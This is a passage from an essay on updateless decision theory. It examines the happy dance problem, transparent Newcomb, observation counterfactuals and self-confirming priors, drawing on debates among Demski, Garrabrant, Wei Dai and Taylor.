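| Value given the predictor's accuracy | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Material conditional | $497,990 | $10,901 |
| Conditioning on the conditional | $500,500 | $501,000 |

The material conditional leads to the better choice here for the same reason it led to the worse one in the happy dance. The agent treats an unexpected response as bad news about the observation, which is correct in this problem. But the method is unreliable. If the agent began 99 percent sure that it would take both boxes, the two responses would be equally unexpected on seeing a full box, and the extra $1,000 would lead it to take both.

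*The Happy Dance Problem* makes the comparison directly, with dancing in place of leaving the small box. According to Demski, the probabilities for observations and actions don't contain enough information to distinguish the two problems. Conditioning on the conditional therefore also gives $450 and $500 in the version of the happy dance where the money depends on the agent's policy, although in that version dancing is really worth $720 and not dancing is worth $200.

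### Conditioning for every copy

Garrabrant anticipated the difficulty and suggested a repair. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent and shows it a full box, there are two instances of the agent, the copy and the one in front of the real boxes. Garrabrant proposes fixing the response of both. Neither can affect the probability of its own observation, but the copy can affect what the real agent sees.

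The calculation is simple if the agent starts with the copy's response. The copy always sees a full box, so supposing that it leaves the small box is ordinary conditioning, which raises the probability that the real box is full to 0.99. The agent then fixes its own response to a full box, which doesn't change that probability. Leaving the small box has an expected value of $990,010, while the same steps give $11,000 for taking both, so the agent correctly leaves the small box.

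Garrabrant proposes fixing both responses simultaneously, which can fail if taken literally. Suppose the agent and its copy always respond alike, and each leaves the small box with probability x when it sees a full box. Since the copy always sees a full box, the chance that both are disposed to leave the small box is x, and it is also x given that the real box is full. The contents of the real box are then independent of the response, and the closest Q keeps the chance of a full box at 1/2 for every x below 1. The predictor's accuracy no longer affects the calculation, so the agent takes both boxes again. The proposal therefore needs an order in which to fix the responses, or some other way to hold the predictor's accuracy constant.

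Garrabrant himself finds it unsatisfying that the agent must know in advance where all its copies are. There may also be no copy to find. In the card game, Bob may predict well what Alice would do with a low card by reasoning about her, without running anything that would count as a second Alice. If Alice fixed only the responses of her exact copies, she would miss her influence on him.

Causal decision theorists have a related idea. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that think they may be inside the predictor's simulation. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, such an agent might take one box to cause the predictor to fill it. The agent must believe that the predictor is running a simulation of it, but it doesn't need to know whether it is the simulated agent or the real one.

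### An updateless causal theory

The problem of locating copies also came up in the comments under *The Happy Dance Problem*. A reader suggested that the puzzle arises only for evidential reasoning and that a causal network would avoid it. A causal network is a diagram with a node for each variable, arrows from causes to effects, and a table at each node listing its probabilities given each setting of its direct causes. The reader proposed drawing an arrow from the money to the agent, then considering a different strategy by changing how the agent's node behaves and leaving the money's node alone.

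Demski replied that an updateless CDT of this kind would change the conditional probabilities in the agent's table, whereas ordinary CDT sets the action itself. In the happy dance problem, this is the same as conditioning on the conditional, so the agent would decline to dance but take both transparent boxes. He added that the two methods could differ if the direct causes of the action in the network differed from the agent's observations.

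The reader answered that the choice depends on which nodes the agent treats as its own. If the agent controls nothing inside the predictor, it takes both boxes even when the large one is closed. If the agent knows the predictor simulates it in full, it can plan as though its strategy also sets the prediction, and so takes only the large box even when both are transparent. The reader conceded that some "magical process" has to pick out the right nodes.

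Demski agreed about the labelling but said the proposal didn't address a second difficulty, how to calculate a strategy's expected utility. The agent can't just set its node to one action, because a strategy gives different actions in different circumstances, and supposing material conditionals leads back to the dance. The best reading he could find was that the agent changes the table at the node. He accepted that this works if the agent already knows which nodes it controls, and he offered observation counterfactuals as a less magical way to get the same result.

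## What extra information does a counterfactual about one's own response carry?

In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski writes "on seeing the money, I would dance" as M □→ H, where M stands for getting the money and H for dancing. He intends this observation counterfactual to describe what the agent's code does given a certain input. An agent that gets no money still has code, so M □→ H can be true of it. When there is no money, the material conditional M → H is true of every agent, while M □→ H is true only of agents that would dance.

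Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, asked in the comments why this needed a new symbol. He would have written S('M') = 'H', meaning that the program S returns H when given M. Either way, the statement gives one entry in the agent's policy, and that entry holds even if S is never run on M.

### One firm rule

Demski gives only one rule for these counterfactuals, which is that if M □→ H and M are both true, then H is true. For example, if an agent would dance on seeing the money, and it does see the money, then it dances. Without this rule, an agent that supposed M □→ H would learn nothing about what it does when the money comes.

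Statisticians who study causes have a parallel rule, called consistency. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes decision problems with structural equations. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its causes and a random term for everything the model leaves out. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one deletes its equation and puts that value into the others. Consistency means that nothing else changes if the variable already had that value. When the variable is the money and another equation gives the agent's response to it, consistency amounts to Demski's rule.

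Decision theorists more often use counterfactuals about actions, which describe how the world would respond to the agent. According to *Why would you do that?*, a post by a supporter of CDT, evaluating an act means asking how good the world would be if one chose it. Demski notes that his observation counterfactuals run in the opposite direction, describing how the agent would respond to the world.

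### Dividing the cases without money

The happy dance prior covers three outcomes: no money, money with a dance, and money without one. If every agent is either a dancer or a non-dancer, there are four cases, because the outcome without money splits in two. Let d be the probability that the agent is a dancer. By the firm rule, an agent that gets the money and dances can't be a non-dancer, and one that gets the money and stands still can't be a dancer. This fixes the top row of the table, and d determines the rest:

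| | Dancer | Non-dancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No money | d − 0.4 | 0.9 − d | 0.5 |
| Total | d | 1 − d | 1 |

Since no probability can be negative, d lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The prior doesn't narrow it any further.

The agent can now condition on being a dancer as it would on any ordinary statement. A dancer's chance of getting the money is 0.4/d, so dancing is worth 900 × 0.4/d = 360/d. A non-dancer's chance is 0.1/(1 − d), so not dancing is worth 100/(1 − d).

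| d | Chance of money for a dancer | Chance of money for a non-dancer | Value of dancing | Value of not dancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.167 | $900 | $166.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $720 | $200 |
| 0.783 | 0.511 | 0.46 | $460 | $460 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $450 | $500 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 1 | $400 | $1,000 |

A modeller using a policy variable could write down two versions, one in which the money is unrelated to the policy (the row for d = 0.8) and one in which it is tied to the policy (the row for d = 0.5). At d = 0.8, supposing that the agent is a dancer removes 0.1 each from the cases with money and the cases without it, so the chance of money stays at one half. At d = 0.5, the same supposition removes 0.1 from the cases with money and 0.4 from those without, so the money becomes more likely.

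Every row has the same probabilities for observations and actions, so a method that uses only those probabilities must give the same answer in every row, and that answer will be wrong in some of them.

The two values are equal when 360(1 − d) = 100d, which gives d = 18/23, or about 0.783. This is very close to 0.8, the value at which there is no link. At the switching point, a dancer's chance of getting the money is only about five percentage points higher than a non-dancer's, but that is enough to justify an embarrassment that costs $100. The agent therefore needs to know d quite precisely.

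### What the earlier methods assumed

The material conditional gave $400 for dancing and $166.67 for not dancing, which appear in different rows of the table. To get $400, the agent has to treat every case without money as a dancer's, which makes d equal to 0.9. To get $166.67, it has to treat the same cases as a non-dancer's, which makes 1 − d equal to 0.6. The two weights add up to more than one because both include these cases.

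These are also the lowest values each policy could have, given the prior. Using the material conditional therefore means evaluating each policy by its own worst case, although the two worst cases can't both be true. Dancing ranks higher because its worst case is less bad.

For any observation o and response a, the firm rule gives

P(o | o □→ a) = P(o)P(a|o) / P(o □→ a).

Using the material conditional replaces the denominator, P(o □→ a), with the material conditional's probability, the largest value P(o □→ a) could have. *Conditioning on Conditionals* keeps the chance of the observation fixed, which amounts to setting P(o □→ a) equal to P(a|o). This is correct if the agent knows that its policy and its observation are independent. In the happy dance, this method makes d equal to 0.8.

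The same assumption explains the error with the transparent boxes. The prior there gave 0.495 to a full box with the small one left behind, and 0.005 to a full box with both taken. Conditioning on the conditional treats the agent as 99 percent likely to be one that would leave the small box, because it does so in 99 percent of the cases where it sees a full one. But the agent was equally likely to have either policy. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of each policy, gives a chance of a full box of 0.495/0.5 = 0.99 for an agent that would leave the small box and 0.005/0.5 = 0.01 for one that would take both. The values are then $990,010 and $11,000, which are correct.

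### The missing numbers

The agent still needs a source for d. Demski concedes that it isn't clear where beliefs about the link between policy and observation come from, and he calls his counterfactuals "almost as mysterious as explicitly giving conditional probabilities" for everything under each policy.

In the happy dance only one number is missing, but many more are missing when there are more possible observations. An agent with twenty possible observations and two actions on each has forty combinations of observation and action, and 39 numbers specify their probabilities. A table that pairs each observation with each policy has 20 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 21 million. The firm rule connects this table to the 39 numbers but leaves nearly all of it undetermined. The agent could not learn millions of entries one by one, so it needs some general reason to expect a link or to expect none.

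### Drawing the link in a causal model

The extra information may come from a causal model. Sjölander's model of the ordinary Newcomb problem includes the prediction, the action, the agent's decision theory, and background factors such as age and education. It also has an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction, since a predictor might notice eye movements or brain activity that depend on how the agent makes decisions. This arrow means the predictor can adapt when someone teaches the agents a different theory. Without it, the predictor would keep making the same predictions from the background factors.

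Sjölander compares the average winnings of populations taught CDT and EDT. He assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction when the population is taught CDT instead of EDT. CDT does better only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is 0.001, so EDT does better even if the teaching has only a very weak effect on the prediction.

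Sjölander includes the arrow because he thinks it fits the usual version of the story. An agent that doesn't know whether the arrow belongs there can't find out from the diagram.

A causal model can also show that knowing d is not enough. Suppose d is 0.5 only because a certain upbringing makes people more likely both to dance and to inherit money. Dancers then get the money 80 percent of the time and non-dancers 20 percent, just as they would with a predictor. An agent that conditions on its policy still values dancing at $720 and not dancing at $200. But changing an agent's policy would not change its upbringing, so an agent that considers only what its policy causes keeps the chance of money at one half, and values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. Observation counterfactuals give an updateless EDT agent the statement to condition on, but they don't settle whether it should condition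 on its policy or consider only what its policy causes.

Everitt and colleagues use models with a hidden state, which holds facts about the agent that it can't observe. Two models can assign the same probabilities to every action and observation but different ones to the hidden state, and a CDT agent may choose differently in each. They leave the choice of model to the modeller's judgement and say that a general principle for it is an open question. Their graphs also omit links that are logical and not causal. If an agent's opponent runs the same source code, the two will act alike, although neither causes the other to act.

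### Knowing how the predictor works

An agent might instead work out the link from the predictor's method. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes a predictor for the ordinary Newcomb problem that needs no special powers. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It also estimates how many people in each category take one box, for instance by running fake games with people who believe they are real.

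In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It is right about 77 percent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

A participant who knows only this accuracy has a 77 percent chance of finding the million if she takes one box and a 23 percent chance if she takes both. Under EDT, one box is worth about $770,000 and two are worth about $231,000. If she also learns how the predictor works and that she is in the larger category, her chance of finding the million is 13.9 percent whatever she does, so one box is worth $139,000 and two are worth $140,000. Neal concludes that a participant who knows this much no longer faces a Newcomb problem, though he thinks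 she should take both boxes even if she doesn't know.

A participant who learns that the predictor works by simulating her has good reason to expect the simulation to choose as she does. A good track record alone is not enough to establish this link between her choice and the prediction. But Neal argues that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts could make predictions nearly perfect, and if so, a nearly perfect record would be evidence of simulation.

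In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent asks what would follow if its decision function gave a different output everywhere it is computed. A predictor that uses categories doesn't compute the function. Neal thinks the theory may then recommend taking both boxes, in which case its defenders can't claim that it makes its followers richer than CDT does. He thinks it may instead recommend taking one box, on the grounds that earlier participants also had decision functions and their choices shaped the prediction, but he calls that "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

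Wei Dai's answer to Demski was close to functional decision theory. In the comments on *The Happy Dance Problem*, he suggested that the link comes from the part of Omega's computation that analyses the agent's program. The result of that analysis should be correlated with what the program does. He had hoped that once researchers understood logical uncertainty, an agent could condition on S('M') = 'H' like any other mathematical statement, and the correlation would follow. He asked whether logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation, already achieves this.

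### Learning the link from experience

Demski's later post *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) gives a partial answer. In it, an agent that uses logical induction plays the transparent Newcomb problem many times against a perfect predictor, with $100 in the small box and $1,000 or nothing in the large one. The agent normally takes both boxes but occasionally explores by leaving the small one. The predictor foresees this, so the agent sees a full large box only on rounds when it is about to leave the small box.

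Suppose the agent explores on 1 percent of rounds. Whenever it has seen a full box, it has left the small one, so it becomes almost certain that this is how it responds to a full box. But on the other 99 percent of rounds, its program would have taken both boxes if it had seen a full one. P(a|o) is 1, while P(o □→ a) is 0.01. The agent also never learns what happens if it takes both boxes after seeing a full one, so if it starts out believing that the result would be very good or very bad, it never sees evidence that could correct the belief.

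Demski points out that the agent nevertheless has the data it needs. On each round, it can run its own program with a full box as the input and record the result. Over 10,000 rounds, it would find about 100 on which the program leaves the small box, and the large box would be full on all of them. On the other 9,900, the program takes both boxes, and the large box would be empty. The agent could learn from this that leaving the small box is worth $1,000 and taking both is worth $100.

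Logical induction learns what the program does with a full box as input, but we lack a decision procedure that uses this fact in the right way. Demski had no working algorithm for one, and he has since withdrawn his support for the general direction of the post, though he would welcome a version that worked. The method also depends on the agent's policy varying from round to round, because an agent that always had the same policy would have nothing to compare it with.

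*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learning agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that reads its policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At an accuracy of 0.75, that probability ranges from 25 percent for an agent that always takes both boxes to 75 percent for one that always takes one. The agent consistently found the best policy, but it had full information about how the rewards worked, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could discover the link between its policy and the prediction for itself.

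### Starting with the link in the prior

Finally, a reasonable prior may already link an agent's response to the responses of similar agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. Universes that a shorter program can describe get higher probability. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can describe their shared features once. So before the agent has met any others, it already expects similar agents to behave alike.

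Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, so learning about one gives the agent information about the other. They use this to defend EDT-style reasoning about actions. For instance, an agent playing against an identical copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

The theorem guarantees some link, but not one strong enough to affect a given choice. Even if it applied directly to the happy dance, it would only rule out a d of exactly 0.8. The agent would still have to find out whether d was 0.79, where it should stand still, or 0.77, where it should dance.

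## Is there a fact about what an agent would do on seeing something it never sees?

The table for d depends on the assumption that an agent that never gets the money is still either a dancer or a non-dancer. The simplest defence of this assumption is that the agent is a computer program. A deterministic program that always halts has a definite output for every input, including inputs it never receives.

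Wei Dai took this view in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced UDT. The agent is a program S that takes a string containing all its memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision. Every program that calls S on the same input gets the same output. Wei Dai treats the physical world as one of these programs, with S running somewhere inside it.

He writes counterfactual mugging as a short program. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". On tails, it runs Omega's routine, which examines S to predict what it returns on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". S never receives "heads" in the tails branch, but the prediction can still be right or wrong. Even if the routine is imperfect, paying is the better output as long as it raises the chance of the prize on tails by more than one percentage point.

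On this reading, S('M') = 'H' is true or false in the same way as "91 is prime". This is why Wei Dai doubted that the new symbol in *The Happy Dance Problem* adds anything for a deterministic program. If S returns a dance on M and does receive M, it dances, so Demski's firm rule holds automatically. The program notation is more informative, because a function has exactly one output for each input, so exactly one of "it would dance" and "it would not dance" is true. The firm rule alone allows agents for which neither is true.

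The program notation also avoids a problem with the firm rule, which philosophers call modus ponens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, most theorists accept the rule for simple statements but argue about it when one "would" statement contains another. In one example, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then even without the order the prisoner would have died. Since the soldier did shoot, the rule implies that the prisoner would have died without the order. But that seems false, because a loyal soldier would not have shot without the order. The program notation doesn't need one "would" inside another, because a program that receives two observations in a row just has a longer input.

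### Can the statement vary when its condition is false?

In the 2020 discussion where Taylor said that the agent should update first, she and Demski also argued about whether the program reading already assumes real counterfactuals. Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes counterfactual nonrealism, the position that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes, the observations it gets, and its uncertainty beforehand about which action it will take. Demski said that an agent has more or less abandoned this position if it conditions on A(obs) = act, where A is the function from its observations to its actions.

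Taylor disagreed, and called A(obs) = act a conditional but not a counterfactual. She illustrated the difference with two sentences that also appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows.

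Demski answered that a counterfactual is real if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. He applied this test to Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for money if a coin lands tails and may hand over the prize if it lands heads. The agent has seen the coin land heads but doesn't yet know whether it will get the prize.

| What the agent might condition on | Once it knows the coin landed heads | Can it still vary? |
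|---|---|---|
| "Not tails, or I pay" | True of every agent | No |
| The probability of paying, given tails | Zero divided by zero, so undefined | No |
| A(tails) = pay | True of some agents, false of others | Yes |

By this test, a nonrealist can use the first two but not the third. Demski's nonrealist can say only that Omega has some procedure for working out "what the agent would have done on tails", and that none of its results is the correct one. That would be a difficulty for all problems with predictors. If the coin lands heads, the agent never responds to tails, so without a fact about how it would have responded, a "perfect" prediction has nothing to match.

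The middle row depends on defining conditional probability as a ratio. Earlier in the same discussion, about a different problem, Demski suggested treating it as a basic notion instead. An agent that did so could keep a probability of paying given tails after it had ruled tails out, and this probability might also pass the test.

Taylor replied that Demski's point holds when the observation is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, asking what the agent would do if it were odd means supposing that mathematics came out differently. If the observation is a sensory input, she said, A(obs) = act is an ordinary logical fact, and she had no objection to a causal account of the machine that runs the code. Demski accepted this. So both allow that a program has a definite response to an input it never gets. Taylor wanted to avoid supposing that a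 program returns something other than what it does.

### Supposing that one was built differently

An agent that compares policies seems to need exactly that supposition. But if S returns "stand still" on M, then S('M') = 'H' is mathematically false, and an agent that reasons from it far enough will reach a contradiction.

Taylor's example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X instead of Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. It still believes that it could have taken Y, but a world in which A returns Y is contradictory. Taylor's solution, policy-dependent source code, is to imagine a world in which the robot's code is different. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on reading that its code was A, it would have had a different policy. The same program can't produce two policies, so its code would have been something else, say B, and it would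 not have read "A".

To suppose that it has a different policy, the robot must therefore suppose that it was built differently. Its programmers would have written B because something earlier was different, perhaps a random event or the starting state of the universe. What the robot reads about its own code then depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading about that code. Taylor accepts that this breaks the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its past actions. The advantage is that the robot never has to reason about an impossible world.

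This also lets outsiders evaluate the agent's choice. Under nonrealism, an agent chooses by material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I lose money". Once it knows that it took X, all conditionals that begin "if I took Y" are trivially true, so another agent that knows more can't use them to judge the choice. Taylor had been a nonrealist until shortly before the post, and this problem was one of her reasons for changing her mind.

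Demski objected that the supposition might change far too much. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between a left path that always pays $10 and a right path that pays $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must suppose that its program goes right despite what it has learned. The most likely worlds where that is true may differ from the real one in other ways, including what the right path pays. If the agent expects $100 there, it will go right and get $5.

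He then sketched how this could happen repeatedly. Some programs could have a built-in exception that makes them go right, after at least N rounds, if right turns make up no more than 1/N of the total. If a tenth of these programs exist in worlds with very high rewards, the agent can expect to find one of them by about N = 10. Each time the agent's own share of right turns falls to one in ten, that program would go right, so the agent does too. The agent would average 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50 a round and never settle on the left path. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason, since Taylor had not given a decision procedure.

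Taylor replied that holding the program fixed is even stranger. When an agent that thinks it maximises some utility supposes that it goes right, it can conclude that going right is best by that utility, that it has been maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser at all. Someone who holds the program fixed must draw the first conclusion, even though left is plainly better. Taylor found the other two easier to believe. She granted that worlds containing such agents might be odd in ways that cause trouble, and compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion, a standard problem for EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Demski then found her idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example.

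His worry seems right as far as it goes. The agent on the two paths makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that dances. If an upbringing made people both dance and inherit money, it would mislead the agent on the two paths too, because when that agent imagined responding differently, it would also imagine having had a different childhood.

Another commenter suggested a smaller change, which Taylor accepted as one version of her idea. The agent supposes that its code is A′, which is like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The payoffs on the two paths stay at $10 and $5, and the chance of money in the happy dance stays at one half. A predictor that reads the agent's code reads A′, so an agent facing the transparent boxes can still see that its response affects what they contain.

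The smaller change has its own difficulties. If a predictor copied the code yesterday, the agent must decide whether to edit the copy as well. This is the problem of locating copies that Garrabrant ran into. Taylor also noted that inserting special cases is a "stupid" way to change a program, and that someone could design a problem that punishes agents for it.

### Are "would" statements always true or false?

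Long before anyone applied "would" statements to programs, philosophers argued about whether such statements always have truth values. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained them by comparing possible worlds. For Stalnaker, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the closest world where A holds, meaning the one most like the actual world. Lewis thought several worlds could tie for closest, and required C to hold in all of them.

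Stalnaker accepted and Lewis rejected a principle called conditional excluded middle, which holds that either C would be so if A were, or C would not be so if A were. Lewis's counterexample, borrowed from W. V. Quine, concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. A world where both are Italian seems no closer to the actual world than one where both are French. Lewis therefore counted it false that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, and also false that he would not have been. Stalnaker replied that "closest" is vague here, and that every way of making it precise makes one of the two statements true, but nothing settles which.

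The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument from probability for Stalnaker's side. Most people say there is a 50 percent chance that a fair coin nobody ever flips would land heads if someone flipped it, and a 50 percent chance that it would land tails. The two statements can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100 percent, as the principle requires.

### An agent that randomises

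The principle makes no difference for a deterministic program, which has one output per input. But suppose the agent in the happy dance problem decides with a chance device, which runs only if the money comes and then makes the agent dance with probability 0.8.

On Lewis's view, it is then false that the agent would have danced and false that it would not have. "It would dance" is true only in the cases where the agent gets the money and does dance, which have probability 0.4. If the agent conditions on this statement, it becomes certain of the money and values dancing at $900. By the same reasoning, it values not dancing at $1,000. It makes the right choice, but both values fail the averaging test because they are far above the $460 it expects overall. The agent has in effect updated on getting the money, which it was trying not to do. In counterfactual mugging, a randomising agent that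 reasoned this way would refuse to pay, because supposing "I would pay if asked" would make it certain that Omega was asking.

Even this result relies on the principle that if the agent gets the money and dances, then it is true that it would dance on getting the money. Lewis and Stalnaker both accept this principle, but some philosophers doubt it where chance is involved. If a coin is tossed once and lands heads, it sounds odd to infer that it would have landed heads if tossed. If these philosophers are right, "it would dance" may never be true of the randomising agent, and the agent would then have nothing to condition on.

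Stalnaker's view gives better values. If the agent treats the dance like the unflipped coin, it gives "I would dance" a probability of 0.8 whether or not the money comes, so the chance of money stays at one half and the values are the correct $450 and $500.

But it is hard to say what makes the statement true when the device never runs. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle implies that physicalism, the view that physical facts settle all the others, is false, and it accepts both the principle and this conclusion. On that view, two agents who never get the money could be physically identical and still differ in whether they would have danced. A predictor that knew every physical fact about them could not tell them apart. If instead, as Stalnaker holds, nothing settles which statement is true, the predictor has no settled fact to predict.

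An agent can avoid the dispute by conditioning on a different statement, "if the money came, I would dance with probability p". This can be true when the money never comes, and Lewis can accept it, because the chance of dancing may be the same in all the closest worlds even if the agent dances in only some of them. If the policy has no link to whether the money comes, it is worth 0.5 × (1,000 − 100p) dollars, so the best p is zero. A programmer could also avoid the dispute by giving S the random digits as part of its input, which makes S deterministic again.

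### From programs to people

A person has no source code that anyone can read, and no fixed list of inputs. In Wei Dai's setup, each input contains everything the agent remembers and senses, so getting the same money in a kitchen and in a crowded office would be two different inputs. Suppose a woman would dance in her kitchen but not at the office. Then the question "Would she dance if she got the money?" has no definite answer until someone says where she gets it. The same problem arises for a program if the question about it is equally vague.

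Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, argues that this looseness is common and fundamental. In one of Quine's examples, whether Caesar would use the atom bomb or catapults if he commanded a modern war depends on whether the speaker has in mind his ruthlessness or the weapons he knew. J. L. Mackie gives the example of a wet match, which would not have lit if someone had struck it, unless that person was the careful sort who would have dried it first. Lewis and Stalnaker both allowed that context and a speaker's purposes help to settle such cases, but thought that enough of them have definite answers. Rieger doubts this and concludes that "would" statements are unsuitable for describing a world independent of our minds.

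The dance seems a better case than Caesar, because there is a living person to examine. Quine thought that a disposition such as fragility is a physical state, and that "it would break if struck" stands in for a description of the glass that science will eventually supply. On this view, a claim about what the woman would do in a fully described situation is a claim about her brain or, if her brain is partly random, about how likely it is to produce each action. Such a claim can be as factual as one about a program, though it is much harder to check. Nobody can test her response and then restore her to how she was, and she may change before the money comes.

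How much the vagueness of the counterfactual matters depends on the decision problem. The driver in the desert wants to know whether the hitchhiker would pay her once they reach the city. If he would pay whatever the weather and whichever cash machine they used, she doesn't need to specify those details. If he would pay only when in a good mood, she can still estimate how likely that is, and he can consider how much a firmer resolution would raise the chance that he pays.

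## What if the problem's probabilities contradict the agent's own choice?

The agent in the happy dance problem finds dancing embarrassing, but its prior puts an 80 percent chance on dancing if it gets the money. In the comments on *The Happy Dance Problem*, a reader asked how both could be true, since an updateless agent that chose well would never dance and so should not expect to. The reader added that Demski himself had raised the same objection to the Smoking Lesion problem.

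Demski agreed that the issue was serious and said he hadn't thought of it when he wrote the post. He then went through several defences and answered each one. The first is that only an agent that learns has to end up with accurate beliefs about its own behaviour. An updateless agent never revises its prior, so nothing corrects a mistaken belief that it will dance. But Demski thought that being wrong about oneself was a particularly damning failure, and that a designer might be able to construct a prior that prevents it.

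### Priors that confirm themselves

Suppose a designer does this for an agent that judges its responses by material conditionals. If the agent is certain it would dance if it got the money, "no money, or dance" rules out nothing it thought possible. The chance of money stays at P(M), and dancing is worth 900 · P(M). But "no money, or no dance" rules out every outcome with money, so refusing is worth 0 and the agent dances, as it expected.

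If the agent is instead certain that it would refuse, refusing is worth 1,000 · P(M) and dancing is worth 0. It refuses, again as it expected. With P(M) at 0.5, the values are:

| Prior chance of dancing, given money | Value of dancing | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $500 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | $400 | $166.67 | Dance |
| 1 | $450 | $0 | Dance |

Demski calls the first and last of these priors fixed points, because the agent's choice matches its initial belief about itself. The original prior is not a fixed point, since an agent that gives itself an 80 percent chance of dancing then dances every time. If it corrected its estimate to fit its behaviour, it would move to the bottom row. So would an agent starting anywhere above about 0.54, while one starting below that would move to the top row. At the threshold itself the two values are equal, so the agent could dance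 about 54 percent of the time and be right about itself, but a slight error in either direction would push it away from that point.

So an accurate prior doesn't fix the method, because the material conditional still favors whichever response the agent already expects. It also makes the mistake harder to notice. The original values failed the averaging test, but the values of an agent certain that it will dance pass, because it expects $450, values dancing at $450, and gives the false value of $0 for refusing no weight in the average. This agent would still dance if dancing cost it $999 of the $1,000. An agent certain that it will refuse would do so even if it enjoyed dancing.

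### Choosing the better fixed point

An obvious remedy is for the agent or its designer to compare the two fixed points and choose the better one. Refusing gives $500 and dancing gives $450, so the agent refuses.

Demski thinks this remedy supports his original point. An agent that compares fixed points is asking which prior it would have under each policy, rather than conditioning on a statement within a single prior, and someone has to specify the chance of money in each. In the version of the problem where 80 percent of dancers and 20 percent of non-dancers get the money, the fixed point for dancing is worth $720 and the one for not dancing is worth $200, so the agent should dance. The comparison gives the right answer in both versions only if the agent already knows how the money depends on its policy.

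The agent therefore needs a richer counterfactual than the material conditional, but it may not be able to get one. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that the question of what would be true if a program returned a different output from its actual one is not well posed.

An agent can get accurate beliefs about itself from a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult it before acting. The oracle's answers must be consistent with the behaviour they lead to. Each complete set of answers that meets this condition is a fixed point, and there may be more than one. If an agent and its predictor consult the same oracle, selecting the fixed point in which the agent leaves the small box also determines the prediction.

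But a predictor might work out the oracle's answers by a slightly different method, without consulting it. In the calculation, selecting a different fixed point for the agent would then leave the prediction unchanged, even though the prediction and the agent's choice would agree in reality. This is much like Garrabrant's difficulty with locating copies. Demski raised a second problem. If the oracle's answers count as part of what the agent observes, a policy must include a response to every set of answers the oracle might give, including answers about that same policy. He wasn't sure what kind of object a policy would then be.

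He went on to doubt whether an agent should have probabilities for its own actions at all. In one proposal he mentions, the agent decides while it constructs the fixed point and has nothing left to decide afterwards. He still defends the post as a warning about how not to define UDT, and he suspects the material conditional would fail in another way even if the agent always found the best fixed point.

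### Putting an agent into a decision problem

The reader's objection applies to more than the happy dance, because anyone can write down probabilities that would be false of the agent they are meant for. Demski has since proposed a way to check for this. He starts with the agent's subjective state, meaning its probabilities and utilities at one moment. A decision-point is a subjective state together with a set of available actions. A decision procedure, such as CDT or EDT, is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action.

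A decision problem is then a process that takes a decision procedure as input and produces a history of the world and its utility. The process may include chance events. It can run the procedure on several decision-points, but it cannot access the procedure's source code.

The transparent Newcomb problem fits this definition. Omega first runs the procedure on the decision-point of someone who sees a full box, then fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the result. The process then runs the procedure again on what the agent actually sees. These steps work for any procedure.

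Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities in the decision-points are correct when that procedure makes the choices. He gives two versions of the condition. Let P be the probabilities of different histories when the process uses the procedure.

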